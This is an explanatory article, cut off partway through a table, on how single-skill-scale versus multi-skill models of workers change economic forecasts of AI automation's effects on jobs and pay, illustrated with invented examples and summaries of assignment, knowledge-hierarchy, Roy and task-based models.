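# One skill scale or many skills: how the model of workers changes forecasts of AI automation

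## Two ways in which workers can differ

Any forecast of how artificial intelligence (AI) will affect jobs and pay includes a description of workers, and economists have two standard ones. In a single-scale model, also called a skill ladder, one number per worker determines how productive that worker is in every task. Economists call these differences vertical. In a many-skill model, each worker has a separate level for each of several skills, so someone ahead at one kind of work can be behind at another. Economists call these differences horizontal. The choice of model affects which workers a forecast shows losing out to AI and which other jobs it shows as open to them.

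Ana and Ben are lawyers who do the same job at the same firm for the same salary. Ana is better at drafting, and Ben is better with clients. Then the firm buys software that does the drafting. A single-scale model ranks them equally because they have the same job and pay, so it predicts that the software will affect their pay equally. A many-skill model predicts that Ben will earn more than Ana, because the remaining work is client work. *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI* (Freund and Mann, 2025) uses nearly this example. In its model, the lawyer who specialises in document processing loses, and the colleague who is better at client engagement gains. Whether Ana earns less than before, or only less than Ben, also depends on how much the software raises or lowers pay across the occupation.

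### Where the words come from

The terms "horizontal differentiation" and "vertical differentiation" come from the study of competing products. Gabszewicz and Thisse (1986), in *On the Nature of Competition with Differentiated Products*, explain them with two shops that sell the same goods on a road with houses along one stretch. The shops are horizontally differentiated if both stand among the houses, because the residents near each shop prefer that one. They are vertically differentiated if both stand beyond the last house, one farther out than the other, because every resident then prefers the nearer shop and the farther one stays in business only by charging less.

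The same idea applies to products with several attributes. Two products are vertically differentiated if one has more of everything that buyers want, and horizontally differentiated if each has more of some attributes than the other. Gabszewicz and Thisse credit the distinction to the economist Kelvin Lancaster, writing in 1979, though the example of the street with two shops comes from Harold Hotelling in 1929. Schmutzler (2025), in *Hotelling Meets Shaked and Sutton*, tells the two cases apart by whether all buyers would pick the same product at equal prices.

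The same distinction applies to labour, with workers in the place of products and tasks in the place of buyers. Two workers differ vertically if one is more productive at every task, and horizontally if which of them is more productive depends on the task. Ruckes and Stahl (2025), in *Horizontal Differentiation of Tasks and Skills*, model the purely horizontal extreme, with three skills and three tasks, where all workers are equally productive at their own best task and nobody is better overall. They say that almost all models of how workers and firms match treat labour as vertically differentiated.

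### Tasks, occupations and two kinds of advantage

A task is a unit of work that someone can assign to a person or a machine. Autor (2026), in his MIT lecture slides *Skills, Tasks, and Technologies (Part 1)*, defines a skill as a worker's capability at performing tasks. An occupation is a bundle of tasks. Freund and Mann observe that most economists may be better at data analysis than at email but still have to answer their email. When Freund and Mann had a language model estimate how each occupation divides its time among 38 kinds of task, only 2 percent of occupations spent more than half their time on one kind.

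The table adds a third lawyer, Cleo, and gives invented figures for what each of the three can do in an hour.

| Worker | Drafting (pages per hour) | Client work (queries per hour) |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 4 |
| Ben | 4 | 6 |
| Cleo | 3 | 2 |

Absolute advantage means being more productive than another worker at a given task. Ben has an absolute advantage over Cleo in both columns. Comparative advantage means giving up less of other work than another worker would to produce the same amount at a given task. In an hour of client work, Ben answers six queries and gives up four pages of drafting, or two thirds of a page per query. Cleo gives up a page and a half per query. Cleo therefore has a comparative advantage over Ben in drafting, even though she drafts more slowly than he does. If the firm has one hour of each worker's time to assign, it does well to put Cleo on the contracts and Ben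 on the phone.

### What a machine can do to a task

Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, distinguish three changes that a technology can make, and their notation helps to keep them apart. For a task that only people can do, a worker's output is

$$\text{output} = \ell \times \gamma \times f(h, r)$$

where $\ell$ is the share of time the worker spends on the task, $\gamma$ is how productive people in general are at it, $h$ is the worker's list of skills, $r$ is the list of skills the task requires, and $f$ measures how well the two match.

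Augmentation raises $\gamma$, which means that a tool makes people more productive at a task they still do. If new software doubles everyone's drafting speed, the first column of the table becomes 12, 8 and 6, and the ratios between the three lawyers stay the same. Automation means that a machine takes over a task from people, so the lawyers no longer do any drafting. Simplification lowers $r$, the skill that the task requires, and less skilled workers gain most from it. Suppose the software suggests whole clauses and the column becomes 7, 6.5 and 6. Cleo's output doubles, Ana's rises by a sixth, and the gap between them nearly closes. Althoff and Reichardt added simplification to the usual categories of augmentation and automation because several experiments with AI tools found the largest gains among weaker performers.

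None of the three words is enough to determine what happens to pay. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025), in *Tasks At Work*, give the example of a better drill, which makes workers more productive only at drilling. That is augmentation, but it can still lower drillers' wages if customers want hardly any more holes than before, because the drilling then takes fewer hours. The label also depends on whose work it describes. Software that automates drafting leaves Ben with more hours for clients, so to him it looks like help. Freund and Mann (2026), in conference slides with the same title as their paper, warn against treating automation and augmentation as a binary.

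Job transformation is the change in an occupation's mix of tasks when some of them are automated. In the slides' example, workers spend 20 percent of their time on a task that a machine then takes over, and 40, 10 and 30 percent on three others. After automation, the shares of the other three tasks grow in proportion, to 50, 12.5 and 37.5 percent. A worker who was good at the automated task now spends that fifth of the week on the other three tasks, and may be better or worse at them.

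Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that human or machine raters judge AI able to do or speed up. Most published rankings of jobs "at risk" rank them by exposure. Exposure is a property of the occupation, so Ana and Ben have the same exposure even though the software pushes their relative pay in opposite directions. Freund and Mann interpret exposure only as a sign of "potential for change". Expertise is knowledge or skill that a task requires and most people lack.

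### One number or several

Each pair of lawyers in the table differs in its own way, and arguments about AI and jobs often run the three patterns together.

**Case (a): workers differ only in amount.** Ana produces twice what Cleo does in both columns, so the firm has no reason to prefer either of them for any particular task. Formally, worker $i$'s productivity in task $t$ is $q_i \times g_t$, where $q_i$ depends only on the worker and $g_t$ only on the task, so the ratio between two workers' productivity is the same in every task. Economists then say that workers supply different quantities of "efficiency units". Acemoglu and Autor (2011), in *Skills, Tasks and Technologies*, set out the best-known model of this type, which divides the workforce into a high-skill and a low-skill group. Within each group, people differ only in how many units they supply, and the model adds the units up.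 The two groups differ in kind because their labour is imperfectly substitutable, so case (a) holds strictly only within a group.

**Case (b): one number per worker, and rank matters more in complex tasks.** Ben is a third more productive than Cleo at drafting and three times as productive at client work. If client work is the more complex task, this is the pattern most single-scale models of automation assume. In these models, productivity is a function $\psi(q, t)$ of the worker's rank $q$ and the task's complexity $t$, and the ratio of a higher-ranked worker's productivity to a lower-ranked worker's rises with $t$. Acemoglu and Autor's chapter also has such a model, with low-, middle- and high-skill workers and a continuous range of tasks from simple to complex.

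**Case (c): several numbers per worker, and no common ranking.** Ana is better at drafting and Ben is better with clients, so no single ranking of the two holds for both skills. Productivity here depends on a list of skills, five for each worker in Althoff and Reichardt's model and 38 in Freund and Mann's. *Multidimensional Sorting* (2025) compares gardeners with cashiers. They earn about the same, but gardening demands more manual skill, so the model assigns the gardener more manual skill than the cashier and less cognitive skill. These skill levels are inferred from pay and job requirements, not measured by testing workers.

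Comparative advantage can arise on a single skill scale as well as under horizontal differentiation. Ben and Cleo are on the same scale and still have comparative advantages, which is why it makes sense to give Cleo the contracts. Comparative advantage is built into case (b), and a paper with the phrase in its title may use either model. The models differ in how many numbers they use to describe a worker. If one number is enough, you can tell from a worker's performance at one task how they will do at all the others, whereas if several are needed, one task tells you less, and you have to measure how much less.

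(A purist could object that a single number need not be a ranking at all. A house's position on Hotelling's street is one number, and the street is the textbook case of horizontal differentiation. In the single-scale models of automation, though, the number stands for quality, and more of it is better.)

Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo take a position in between. They sort American workers into 500 groups by education, gender, age, race and whether they were born abroad, and let comparative advantage vary flexibly between groups. This is far from a single skill scale, but two people in the same group still count as alike, so Ana and Ben would probably be indistinguishable here too.

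Some people can still be better workers overall in case (c), where Ana and Ben are both well ahead of Cleo. *Superstar Teams* (Freund 2024) includes both kinds of difference in one model. Each worker has a level of talent, which is average skill across tasks, and each pair of workers has a "horizontal distance", which is greater the less their strengths overlap. Two equally talented engineers may be far apart if one specializes in materials and the other in electronics. Freund and Mann similarly split pay into a part for a worker's average skill and a part for how well the worker's particular strengths fit the occupation. (They measure pay differences in log points, which are differences in the natural logarithm of pay; 0.1 log points is about 10 percent.) If the fit part turned out to be tiny, a many-skill model would behave almost like a model with a single skill scale, and the extra skill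 measures would add very little.

### Why the single scale became standard

Economists call the two-group model of college and non-college labour the canonical model. In the working-paper version of their chapter, Acemoglu and Autor (2010) describe it as a central organising framework for research on the returns to skill. It expresses Jan Tinbergen's older idea of a race between education and the demand for educated workers in a form that economists can estimate. In his slides, Autor calls the model a theoretical and empirical success and lists studies from Katz and Murphy in 1992 to work still awaiting publication.

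It also needs only two facts about each worker, years of schooling and earnings, which ordinary household surveys record. From these, a researcher can count the hours that graduates and non-graduates work, calculate the college wage premium (how much more graduates earn), and track both over decades.

One known failure of the model concerns the real wages of American workers without a college degree, which fell after 1980 even as these workers became relatively scarcer. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that in the standard version, technology that makes skilled workers more productive always raises the real wages of less skilled workers too, so it cannot produce that fall on its own. Failures like this pushed economists towards models built from tasks, where a machine can take work away from people outright, but some economists still rank workers on a single skill scale. Autor (2026) uses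 a "single index task model" as the baseline for thinking about AI in a later set of slides, *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*. He adds that the difference between a task and a job matters more once comparative advantage varies between groups, and more again when jobs bundle tasks together.

The many-skill model needs much more data. To predict what happens to Ana when drafting is automated, a forecaster needs to know how good she is with clients, and to predict where she might go next, how good she would be at work she has never done. The forecaster cannot learn these things from her diploma or her salary, which is the same as Ben's. Freund and Mann say that leading models of automation leave out job transformation partly because researchers usually cannot observe task-specific skills.

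## Theory with one skill scale: who is displaced and who gains

By describing each worker with one number, economists have used two kinds of model to work out who does which task, what everyone earns, and how both change when a machine is introduced. Assignment models match workers to tasks of different complexity. Knowledge hierarchies put people into teams, where those who know less pass on the problems they cannot solve. Both fit case (b) above, where a higher-ranked worker's lead is largest in the hardest work.

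### Why rank decides who does what

*Comparative Advantage and the Distributions of Earnings and Abilities* (Sattinger, 1975) models grades of labour that take different amounts of time to do tasks of different difficulty. In this model, the relationship between abilities and earnings depends on comparative advantage. Teulings (1995) places workers on a continuous scale of skill and jobs on one of complexity. Highly skilled workers are better at every job, and their advantage is greater in more complex jobs. Teulings estimated the model for the Netherlands and found support for it.

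Stated exactly, with $\psi(q, t)$ again standing for productivity, the condition is that for any higher-ranked worker $q$ and lower-ranked worker $q'$, and any more complex task $t$ and simpler task $t'$,

$$\frac{\psi(q, t)}{\psi(q', t)} > \frac{\psi(q, t')}{\psi(q', t')}$$

Mathematicians call such a function log-supermodular, and Sampson's *Assignment Reversals* calls log-supermodularity the critical assumption in this literature. The example of Ben and Cleo satisfies it if client work is the more complex task.

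The condition is enough to sort workers into tasks in order of rank. Suppose the firm put Cleo on client work and Ben on drafting. Cleo can answer two queries an hour or draft three pages, so she stays with clients only if a query pays at least one and a half times as much as a page. Ben can answer six queries or draft four pages, so he keeps drafting only if a query pays at most two thirds as much as a page. No prices satisfy both, so at least one will switch. The same argument rules out every other pair of workers in the wrong order. Costinot and Vogel (2009) prove in *Matching and Inequality in the World Economy* that, with many ranks and many tasks, each rank has one task and a higher rank always has a more complex task.

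Pay then follows from the assignment. Workers take the task that pays them most, and neighbours on the scale do almost the same task, so their pay differs only by the difference in their productivity at it. If $M(q)$ is the task that workers of rank $q$ do and $w(q)$ is their pay, then

$$\frac{d \ln w(q)}{dq} = \frac{\partial \ln \psi(q, t)}{\partial q} \quad \text{at } t = M(q)$$

If one step up the scale makes a worker 2 percent more productive at their task, that worker earns 2 percent more. Each step raises productivity more in complex tasks, so pay gaps widen when workers move to more complex tasks and narrow when they move to simpler ones.

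Costinot and Vogel use this rule to work out how changes in demand affect workers. If demand shifts towards complex tasks, all workers move to more complex tasks, and more skilled workers' pay rises relative to that of less skilled workers. If demand shifts from the middle towards both ends, workers in the lower part of the scale move to simpler tasks and workers in the upper part move to more complex ones. Pay in the middle then falls relative to pay at both ends, which economists call polarization.

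That model has no machines. Acemoglu and Autor let machines replace people, but their model has only three groups of workers, and they get polarization by assuming that machines replace the middle group. This assumption doesn't explain why machines would replace that group first.

### Why machines may enter in the middle

In Acemoglu and Loebbing's model (*Automation and Polarization*, 2026), firms give each task to whichever worker or machine does it most cheaply. A worker's cost is the wage divided by how much the worker gets done. The figures in this table are invented.

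| Task | Hourly pay | Units per hour | Labour cost per unit | Machine cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | $12 | 4 | $3.00 | $4.00 |
| Middling | $30 | 5 | $6.00 | $4.50 |
| Complex | $90 | 6 | $15.00 | $40.00 |

The machine does the simple task for less than it does the middling one, yet the middling task is the only one it takes over, because the people who do the simple task are cheaper still. Formally, machines stay out of the simplest task as long as

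$$\frac{w(0)}{\psi(0, 0)} < \frac{c}{\kappa(0)}$$

where $w(0)$ is the pay of the lowest-ranked workers, $\psi(0, 0)$ is their productivity in the simplest task, $c$ is the price of a machine and $\kappa(0)$ is the machine's productivity in that task.

Either side of the inequality can keep simple tasks from being automated. In David Autor's explanation of polarization, the right-hand side matters because much low-paid work takes dexterity and know-how that nobody can write down as rules, so machines do it badly and at high cost. Acemoglu and Loebbing add the left-hand side, low pay, and present the two explanations as complementary. The explanations are also linked, because wages in the model depend on what machines can do.

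Raising pay at the bottom should expose simple tasks to automation if low pay is what protects them. In the example, a minimum wage of $20 raises the labour cost of a simple unit to $5, and the machine takes over that task as well. Acemoglu and Loebbing simulate a rise in the American minimum wage from $10.35, the average across states in 2022, to $16.10, the highest state level. Pay rises by up to 10 percent at the bottom and falls by up to 5 percent at the top, and employment falls by about 10 percent, with all the losses among the lowest-ranked workers. This large loss comes from a model with perfectly competitive labour markets, where any minimum wage above the market rate puts some people out of work. A shortage of low-skill workers also encourages automation because it raises pay at the bottom. The paper's historical example is the end of the Bracero programme, which shut about half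 a million Mexican farmworkers out of American agriculture. Farms then replaced labour with machinery.

Low pay does not guarantee that automation starts in the middle of the skill scale. For it to start there, machine productivity must rise faster with task complexity than the least skilled workers' productivity near the bottom of the scale, and more slowly than the most skilled workers' productivity near the top. If either condition fails, automation starts at one end.

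What happens as machines keep getting cheaper depends on where each group of workers compares best with them. There are three possibilities:

- If even the least skilled workers compare better with machines in the most complex task than in the simplest one, automation eventually takes over the whole bottom of the scale.
- If that is true of the most skilled workers but not of the least skilled, automation stays in the middle.
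- If it is true of neither, automation spreads to the top, and people keep the simple tasks.

A single-scale model can represent machines that take over the most complex work, but the forecaster has to decide in advance where on the scale the machine is strong.

### Why pay falls most near the automated tasks

If machines already do a block of tasks in the middle of the complexity range and then become cheaper, the block grows at both edges. Workers at its lower edge move to simpler tasks and push the people already there to even simpler ones, while workers at its upper edge move to more complex tasks.

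The changes in relative pay follow from the rule for pay gaps. Below the block, people now do simpler work, in which rank matters less, so the gaps between them shrink. Suppose ten steps separate the lowest-ranked worker from a worker at the edge of the block, and each step used to add 2 percent to pay but now adds 1 percent. The edge worker's lead over the lowest-ranked worker drops from about 22 percent to about 10 percent. Above the block the gaps widen, so the highest-ranked workers increase their lead over those at the edge. Relative pay therefore falls most for the workers nearest the automated tasks, and the loss shrinks with distance in both directions. Some workers whose own tasks have not been automated also lose relative pay, because displaced workers compete with them.

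Cheaper machines also raise total output, which raises demand for every task that people still do. Whether anyone earns less in absolute terms depends on how large this gain is. In Acemoglu and Loebbing's model, average pay always rises, but they note that this rests on special assumptions, including that machines do not become more expensive as firms buy more of them. The losses from displacement are worst early, when machines do only a few tasks, because the gain in output is small and the workers nearest to those tasks earn less than before. Later the gain is larger, and everyone's pay may rise.

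One group loses at any stage. Norbert Wiener, a pioneer in the study of automation, wrote in 1950 that labour competing with automatic machines would share the economic fate of slave labour. Acemoglu and Loebbing confine this to workers whose strengths and weaknesses across tasks are close to the machine's. Let $\gamma$ be the difference, in log points, between a worker's productivity relative to the machine in the worker's best task and in the worst. Once some tasks are automated,

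$$\text{change in log pay} \leq \gamma - \text{fall in the log price of machines}$$

If $\gamma$ is 0.1 and machines become 0.3 log points cheaper, the worker's pay falls by at least 0.2 log points. The price of a machine limits what a person can earn at any task, and a worker with a small $\gamma$ has no task to move to where that limit is much higher.

The pattern changes when machines take over the simplest tasks, because displaced workers have no simpler tasks to move to. Everyone who works moves to more complex tasks, wage gaps widen along the whole scale, and the least skilled workers do worst. A fall in the price of machines is enough to cause this change, even if the same technology previously hurt workers in the middle most.

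Acemoglu and Loebbing fit their model to American pay in 1980 and to earlier estimates of how automation changed pay up to 2016, a period in which the price of equipment and software fell by 79 percent. In their model, a second fall of the same size again holds down pay in the middle, but it also affects workers nearer the bottom and increases inequality more than the first. They represent AI as a rise in machine productivity at tasks that machines did not already do, scaled to give the same gain in net output as the second price fall. AI leaves pay lower at the bottom and higher at the top than that price fall does.

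The finding about the bottom of the skill scale depends heavily on how the simulation represents AI. In the simulation, AI spreads outwards from the middle of the scale, so it takes over simple tasks as well as complex ones. That assumption is wrong if AI can draft contracts but cannot clean hotel rooms, and cleaning is near the bottom of the scale. The paper itself predicts that AI will mostly affect cognitive tasks that earlier machines could not do, and these need not be at the bottom.

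### Fitting two skills onto one scale

A single scale can hold more than general ability. Acemoglu and Loebbing give an example in which each worker has an abstract skill $a$ and a manual skill $m$, and productivity in task $t$ is

$$\psi = a^{t} \times m^{1-t}$$

with $t$ running from 0 for purely manual tasks to 1 for purely abstract ones. The model still works with one index if the ratio $a/m$ rises along it. The index then orders workers by the kind of work that suits them, and a person further along need not be better at everything. Ana and Ben would have different places on such a scale even though they earn the same.

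This possibility disappears once a forecaster ranks workers by pay, as Acemoglu and Loebbing do in their simulations. The device also fails if a third skill varies independently of the other two, because no single order of workers can then represent all three.

### Teams that pass problems upwards

The assignment models above have tasks and workers but no teams, so they leave out an important part of office work, in which people with less knowledge ask people with more for help. Luis Garicano introduced the knowledge hierarchy in 2000 to explain how firms organise this. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) adds AI to a version in which people differ in how much they know. Knowledge has one dimension in this version, though Ide and Talamàs also have a model with two dimensions.

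Each person has one unit of time and a level of knowledge $z$ between 0 and 1. Work consists of problems whose difficulty is spread evenly between 0 and 1. A person can solve every problem with difficulty below $z$, so someone with $z = 0.6$ can solve 60 percent of them. A worker who gets stuck can ask a solver, and each question takes $h$ units of the solver's time even if the solver doesn't know the answer.

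Take workers who solve 60 percent of problems, a solver who can solve 90 percent, and questions that take half a unit of time. Each worker has questions about 40 percent of the problems and so uses 0.2 units of the solver's time. The solver can serve

$$n = \frac{1}{h(1 - z)} = \frac{1}{0.5 \times 0.4} = 5$$

workers. Five problems go in, the team solves 90 percent of them, and output is 4.5. The same six people working alone would produce $5 \times 0.6 + 0.9 = 3.9$. Suppose competition between firms divides the 4.5 so that each worker earns 0.65 and the solver earns 1.25. Everyone is then better off than alone.

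In this arrangement, the most knowledgeable people become solvers, because knowledge is worth most when it is applied to a whole team's problems. The best solvers work with the best workers, because better workers ask fewer questions, which lets each solver help more of them.

### AI as worker and AI as solver

In this model, all AI agents have the same knowledge, and each takes one unit of computing power to run. An autonomous agent can do whatever a person with that knowledge can do. Computing power is plentiful compared with human time, so there are more agents than people can work with, and some agents work alone. An agent's rent therefore equals what it produces alone. An agent that solves 60 percent of problems produces 0.6 alone, so its rent is 0.6.

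**AI as worker.** Suppose the AI solves 60 percent of problems, as the human workers do. Nobody will pay a person more than 0.6 to do what an agent does for 0.6, so the workers' pay falls from 0.65 to 0.6. The solver can lead five agents, pay $5 \times 0.6 = 3$ in rent, and keep 1.5 of the 4.5. The team's output is unchanged, but the solver now receives the whole gain from teamwork.

**AI as solver.** Now suppose the AI can solve 90 percent of problems, so that its rent is 0.9. Five human workers can share one AI agent as their solver. Together they produce 4.5, pay 0.9 in rent and keep 3.6, or 0.72 each. The human solver's earnings fall from 1.25 to 0.9 because the AI is a perfect substitute. But a person who can solve 98 percent of problems does well by using the same AI as a workforce. Each agent gets stuck on only 10 percent of problems, so one person can serve $1/(0.5 \times 0.1) = 20$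 agents and keep $20 \times (0.98 - 0.9) = 1.6$ after rent.

**AI that can only assist.** Now suppose the same AI can answer questions but cannot take on problems of its own, either for technical reasons or because a regulator forbids it. There are more agents than people can use, so some sit idle and the rent falls to zero. Five workers still produce 4.5 with the AI's help, but they now keep all of it, 0.9 each. The human solver can no longer gain from leading a team, because anyone hired as a worker could earn 0.9 with the free AI.

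| Situation | Pay of a worker who solves 60% | Pay of a solver who solves 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 0.65 | 1.25 |
| Autonomous AI that solves 60% | 0.60 | 1.50 |
| Autonomous AI that solves 90% | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| AI that solves 90% and can only assist | 0.90 | 0.90 to 1.00 |

(The 1.50 and 0.72 are minimums. Depending on how many people there are at each level of knowledge, competition can push them slightly higher.)

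### Who gains as AI improves

Ide and Talamàs call an autonomous AI "basic" if its knowledge matches that of people who were workers before it arrived, and "advanced" if its knowledge matches that of people who were solvers.

Basic AI takes over routine work. The best solvers now lead AI agents, because these are the best workers available, and the most knowledgeable human workers become solvers themselves. People who remain workers get help from less knowledgeable solvers than before, so they solve fewer problems. Ide and Talamàs cite reports that junior analysts in investment banks now have less contact with senior partners. They also cite a 2022 survey in which lawyers working on mergers said automated document review had freed juniors for client work and legal analysis. They call this evidence anecdotal.

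Advanced AI instead moves the least knowledgeable human solvers back to routine work, because it supplies help more cheaply than they can. The least knowledgeable workers get better help than before.

The people who gain from autonomous AI are always at the ends of the scale, and anyone whose knowledge equals the AI's loses. Basic AI leaves the least knowledgeable workers with worse help, but it also lowers the pay of the solvers who help them, so these workers keep a larger share of what they produce. The larger share outweighs the worse help only once AI reaches a certain level, which is still within the basic range. For example, if people are spread evenly over the scale and $h$ is one half, AI that solves 42.5 percent of problems benefits only the most knowledgeable, while AI that solves 85 percent benefits both the most and the least knowledgeable.

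The most knowledgeable people gain from autonomous AI as long as it can't solve every problem. It does the routine work for them, and because each of them leads a large team, even a small fall in the cost of a team member adds up. If AI can solve every problem, they certainly lose, because they have nothing left to add. The result that they gain assumes that giving help takes little time, and an earlier version of the paper shows that AI can harm the people at the top when it takes a lot. It also assumes there is more work than people and AI agents together can do. If there is more computing power than work to use it on, everyone less knowledgeable than the AI becomes unemployed.

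If AI can only assist, the order of who gains most reverses. The least knowledgeable workers gain more from it than from autonomous AI with the same knowledge, because it is free to use and does not compete with them for routine work. The most knowledgeable do better with autonomous AI, because an assistant cannot do their routine work and may compete with them as an adviser. The outcome with assistive AI is more equal, but total output is lower because some computing power lies idle.

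Ide and Talamàs use this difference to reconcile two sets of findings. In experiments where AI assists people, weaker performers tend to gain the most, while job advertisements since ChatGPT's release show falling demand for junior office workers. Both findings can be right if the experiments tested AI as an assistant and employers are treating it as a basic worker. The same AI can also be basic in one country and advanced in another, because being a solver takes more knowledge where people know more or communicate more easily.

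### What one scale implies within an occupation

These models differ on who loses. In the simulation by Acemoglu and Loebbing, AI hurts workers at the bottom of the scale most. In the hierarchy model, people at the bottom gain the most from an AI assistant, while an advanced autonomous AI hurts people whose knowledge is close to its own. A single skill scale is therefore compatible both with findings that AI helps novices and with findings that it hurts them.

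In each model, a worker's rank alone determines how AI affects them. Two people with the same $q$ are equally productive at every task, and two people with the same $z$ can solve exactly the same problems, so AI affects both people in the same way. Displaced workers move to simpler or more complex tasks, or switch between the roles of worker and solver, and their options also depend only on rank.

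In a model with one skill scale, AI can raise the pay of senior lawyers and lower that of juniors, or the reverse, but it must affect equally skilled lawyers the same way. Forecasters usually infer skill from pay, so they make the same forecast for Ana and Ben, who earn the same. If Ben consistently does better than Ana once software drafts the contracts, and lawyers like Ben also do better than lawyers like Ana at other firms, their equal pay cannot explain the difference.

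## Theory with many skills: who is displaced and who gains

The oldest many-skill model dates from 1951, when the economist A. D. Roy asked whether the best hunters hunt and the best fishermen fish. Everyone in Roy's model has some skill at both, can use only one skill at a time, and picks the occupation that pays them more. Roy made the argument in words. In *Comparative Advantage*, another set of lecture slides, Autor (2026) names a 1979 paper by Willis and Rosen as perhaps the first formal version. He credits George Borjas with the 1987 version based on normally distributed skills.

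### Hunters and fishermen

The table gives invented figures for what four people could earn in a day.

| Person | Hunting | Fishing |
|---|---|---|
| Pia | $100 | $60 |
| Rolf | $80 | $50 |
| Sven | $50 | $90 |
| Tess | $40 | $70 |

Pia and Rolf hunt, and earn $90 a day on average. Sven and Tess fish, and earn $80. If they switched to hunting, Sven would lose $40 a day and Tess would lose $30, even though hunters earn $10 more on average. The gap between two occupations' average earnings does not show what a person would gain by switching, though according to the teaching notes *Roy Model Simple Case*, economists of Roy's time presumed that it did. Roy explained that people hunt because they are relatively good at hunting, so their earnings are a poor guide to what anyone else would earn as a hunter.

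Earnings are also more equal when workers choose occupations by comparative advantage than when they are assigned at random. These four earn between $70 and $100, but under random assignment one of them could earn as little as $40. Honore and Heckman (1990), in *The Empirical Content of the Roy Model*, show that this result holds generally in Roy's original model, where the logarithms of skills follow a normal distribution.

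A single skill scale is a special case of this model. If the best hunters were always the best fishermen too, we could rank everybody by one number. If skill also made more difference in fishing than in hunting, the most skilled people would fish and the least skilled would hunt, as in case (b).

Now suppose somebody invents a machine that traps rabbits, and the price of a rabbit falls by 30 percent. Pia can now earn only $70 from hunting, which is still more than she could earn from fishing, so she stays and loses $30. A hunter with the same original pay who could earn $95 from fishing would switch and lose only $5. In Roy's model, people with the same pay can lose different amounts because they have different alternatives. But hunters who stay all lose the same percentage of their pay, because hunting is a single task.

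### Many groups competing for tasks

In the task model of Acemoglu and colleagues, firms decide who does each task, and there can be any number of groups of workers. Group $g$ has productivity $A_g \psi_g(x)$ in task $x$, and machines have productivity $A_k \psi_k(x)$. If $w_g$ is the group's pay and a machine costs 1, the cheapest option determines the cost of the task:

$$p(x) = \min\left\{ \frac{1}{A_k \psi_k(x)},\ \frac{w_1}{A_1 \psi_1(x)},\ \frac{w_2}{A_2 \psi_2(x)},\ \ldots \right\}$$

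Firms make the same cost comparison in Acemoglu and Loebbing's model, where the groups have a fixed order. Here, $\psi_g$ can have almost any shape, and tasks need not lie on a line from simple to complex. Acemoglu and colleagues draw the tasks as a map, with a territory for each group and one for machines.

A group's pay depends on the size of its territory. As long as no group can do another's tasks,

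$$\text{change in log pay} = \frac{1}{\lambda}\,(\text{growth in output} - \text{share of the group's tasks lost})$$

where $\lambda$, which is below 1, measures how easily production can use more of one task and less of another.

Suppose office workers and technicians each earn half of all income, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. Machines take over 10 percent of the office workers' tasks and do them about a fifth more cheaply. Those tasks account for 5 percent of income, so the saving is 1 percent of income. Under assumptions like those in Acemoglu and Loebbing's model, average pay rises by the same 1 percent, which requires output to grow by 5.5 percent. Office workers' pay changes by $(5.5 - 10)/0.5 = -9$ percent, and technicians' pay by $5.5/0.5 = +11$ percent.

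In practice, some tasks could go to either group. Once office workers are cheaper, firms give them tasks that technicians used to do, such as scheduling repairs. That supports office workers' pay and holds down technicians' pay, which may in turn change who is cheapest for other tasks. Acemoglu and colleagues call these ripple effects, and they add up all the rounds in what they call a propagation matrix, $\Theta$:

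$$\text{changes in log pay} = \Theta \times (\text{growth in output} - \text{shares of tasks lost})$$

Each entry in the matrix measures how far a loss of work by one group lowers the pay of another, or its own. For two groups that are moderately good substitutes (an elasticity of substitution of 1), the matrix in this example is

$$\Theta = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

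Office workers' pay now changes by $2 \times 5.5 - 1.5 \times 10 = -4$ percent, and technicians' pay by $2 \times 5.5 - 0.5 \times 10 = +6$ percent. Average pay still rises by 1 percent, but the gap that automation opens between the groups is half as large as before. If the groups were almost interchangeable, both would gain 1 percent.

A group's real pay therefore falls only if the loss of tasks is concentrated on that group, its members are poor substitutes for workers whom automation has spared, and the machines save little money. Acemoglu and colleagues call automation that saves little money "so-so" automation. If machines could do the lost office tasks at a quarter of the old cost, office workers' pay in the example with ripple effects would not fall.

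Ripple effects can also lower the pay of people who lose no tasks to machines. Acemoglu and colleagues use these effects to explain why automating the work of middle-skilled people can reduce pay at the bottom. In single-scale models, losses spread to neighbouring ranks, whereas in a many-skill model they spread to anyone who can do the same work, however far apart the two groups' pay is.

### Pay in a job with several tasks

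Ana and Ben would probably fall into the same group, so telling them apart takes a model of individuals. In the one by Freund and Mann, each worker does every task in the occupation's bundle. If a job has tasks 1, 2 and 3, a worker's output is

$$y = x_1^{\alpha_1} \times x_2^{\alpha_2} \times x_3^{\alpha_3}$$

where $x$ is the amount of each task that gets done and the weights $\alpha$ add up to 1. For a task that people do, $x$ is the worker's skill times the share of working time she spends on it.

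With this formula, the time shares that maximise output are equal to the weights, whatever the worker's skills are. Being fast at drafting makes an hour of drafting yield more pages, but it also makes each extra page worth less to the finished job, and the two effects cancel exactly. Everyone in an occupation therefore divides the week in the same way. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and competition between firms makes pay equal to what the worker produces after the cost of machines. Worker $i$'s log pay is then

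$$w_i = \mu + \sum_\tau a_\tau s_{i\tau} + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $\mu$ is the same for everyone in the occupation, $a_\tau$ is the share of working time that task $\tau$ takes, $s_{i\tau}$ is the logarithm of worker $i$'s skill at that task, and $\varepsilon_i$ is a temporary shock to the worker's productivity. If machines already do some tasks, $a_\tau$ is the task's weight divided by the total weight of the tasks that people still do.

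Write $\bar{s}_i$ for the worker's average skill over all $n$ tasks. The wage equation then splits into two parts that matter for the choice between models:

$$w_i = \mu + \bar{s}_i + \sum_\tau \left(a_\tau - \frac{1}{n}\right)\left(s_{i\tau} - \bar{s}_i\right) + \varepsilon_i$$

The average $\bar{s}_i$ is the vertical part, which raises pay by the same amount in every occupation. The sum is the horizontal part, or fit, which is positive if the worker's strengths are in tasks that take up much of the week.

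Suppose lawyers spend 40 percent of their time drafting, 30 percent with clients and 30 percent checking citations. The next table has new figures for Ana and Ben, in logarithms, and adds an all-rounder called Dev. (A log skill of 0.75 means being about twice as productive as someone with a log skill of 0.)

| Lawyer | Drafting | Clients | Checking | Average skill | Fit | Log pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
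| Ana | 1.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.67 | +0.08 | 0.75 |
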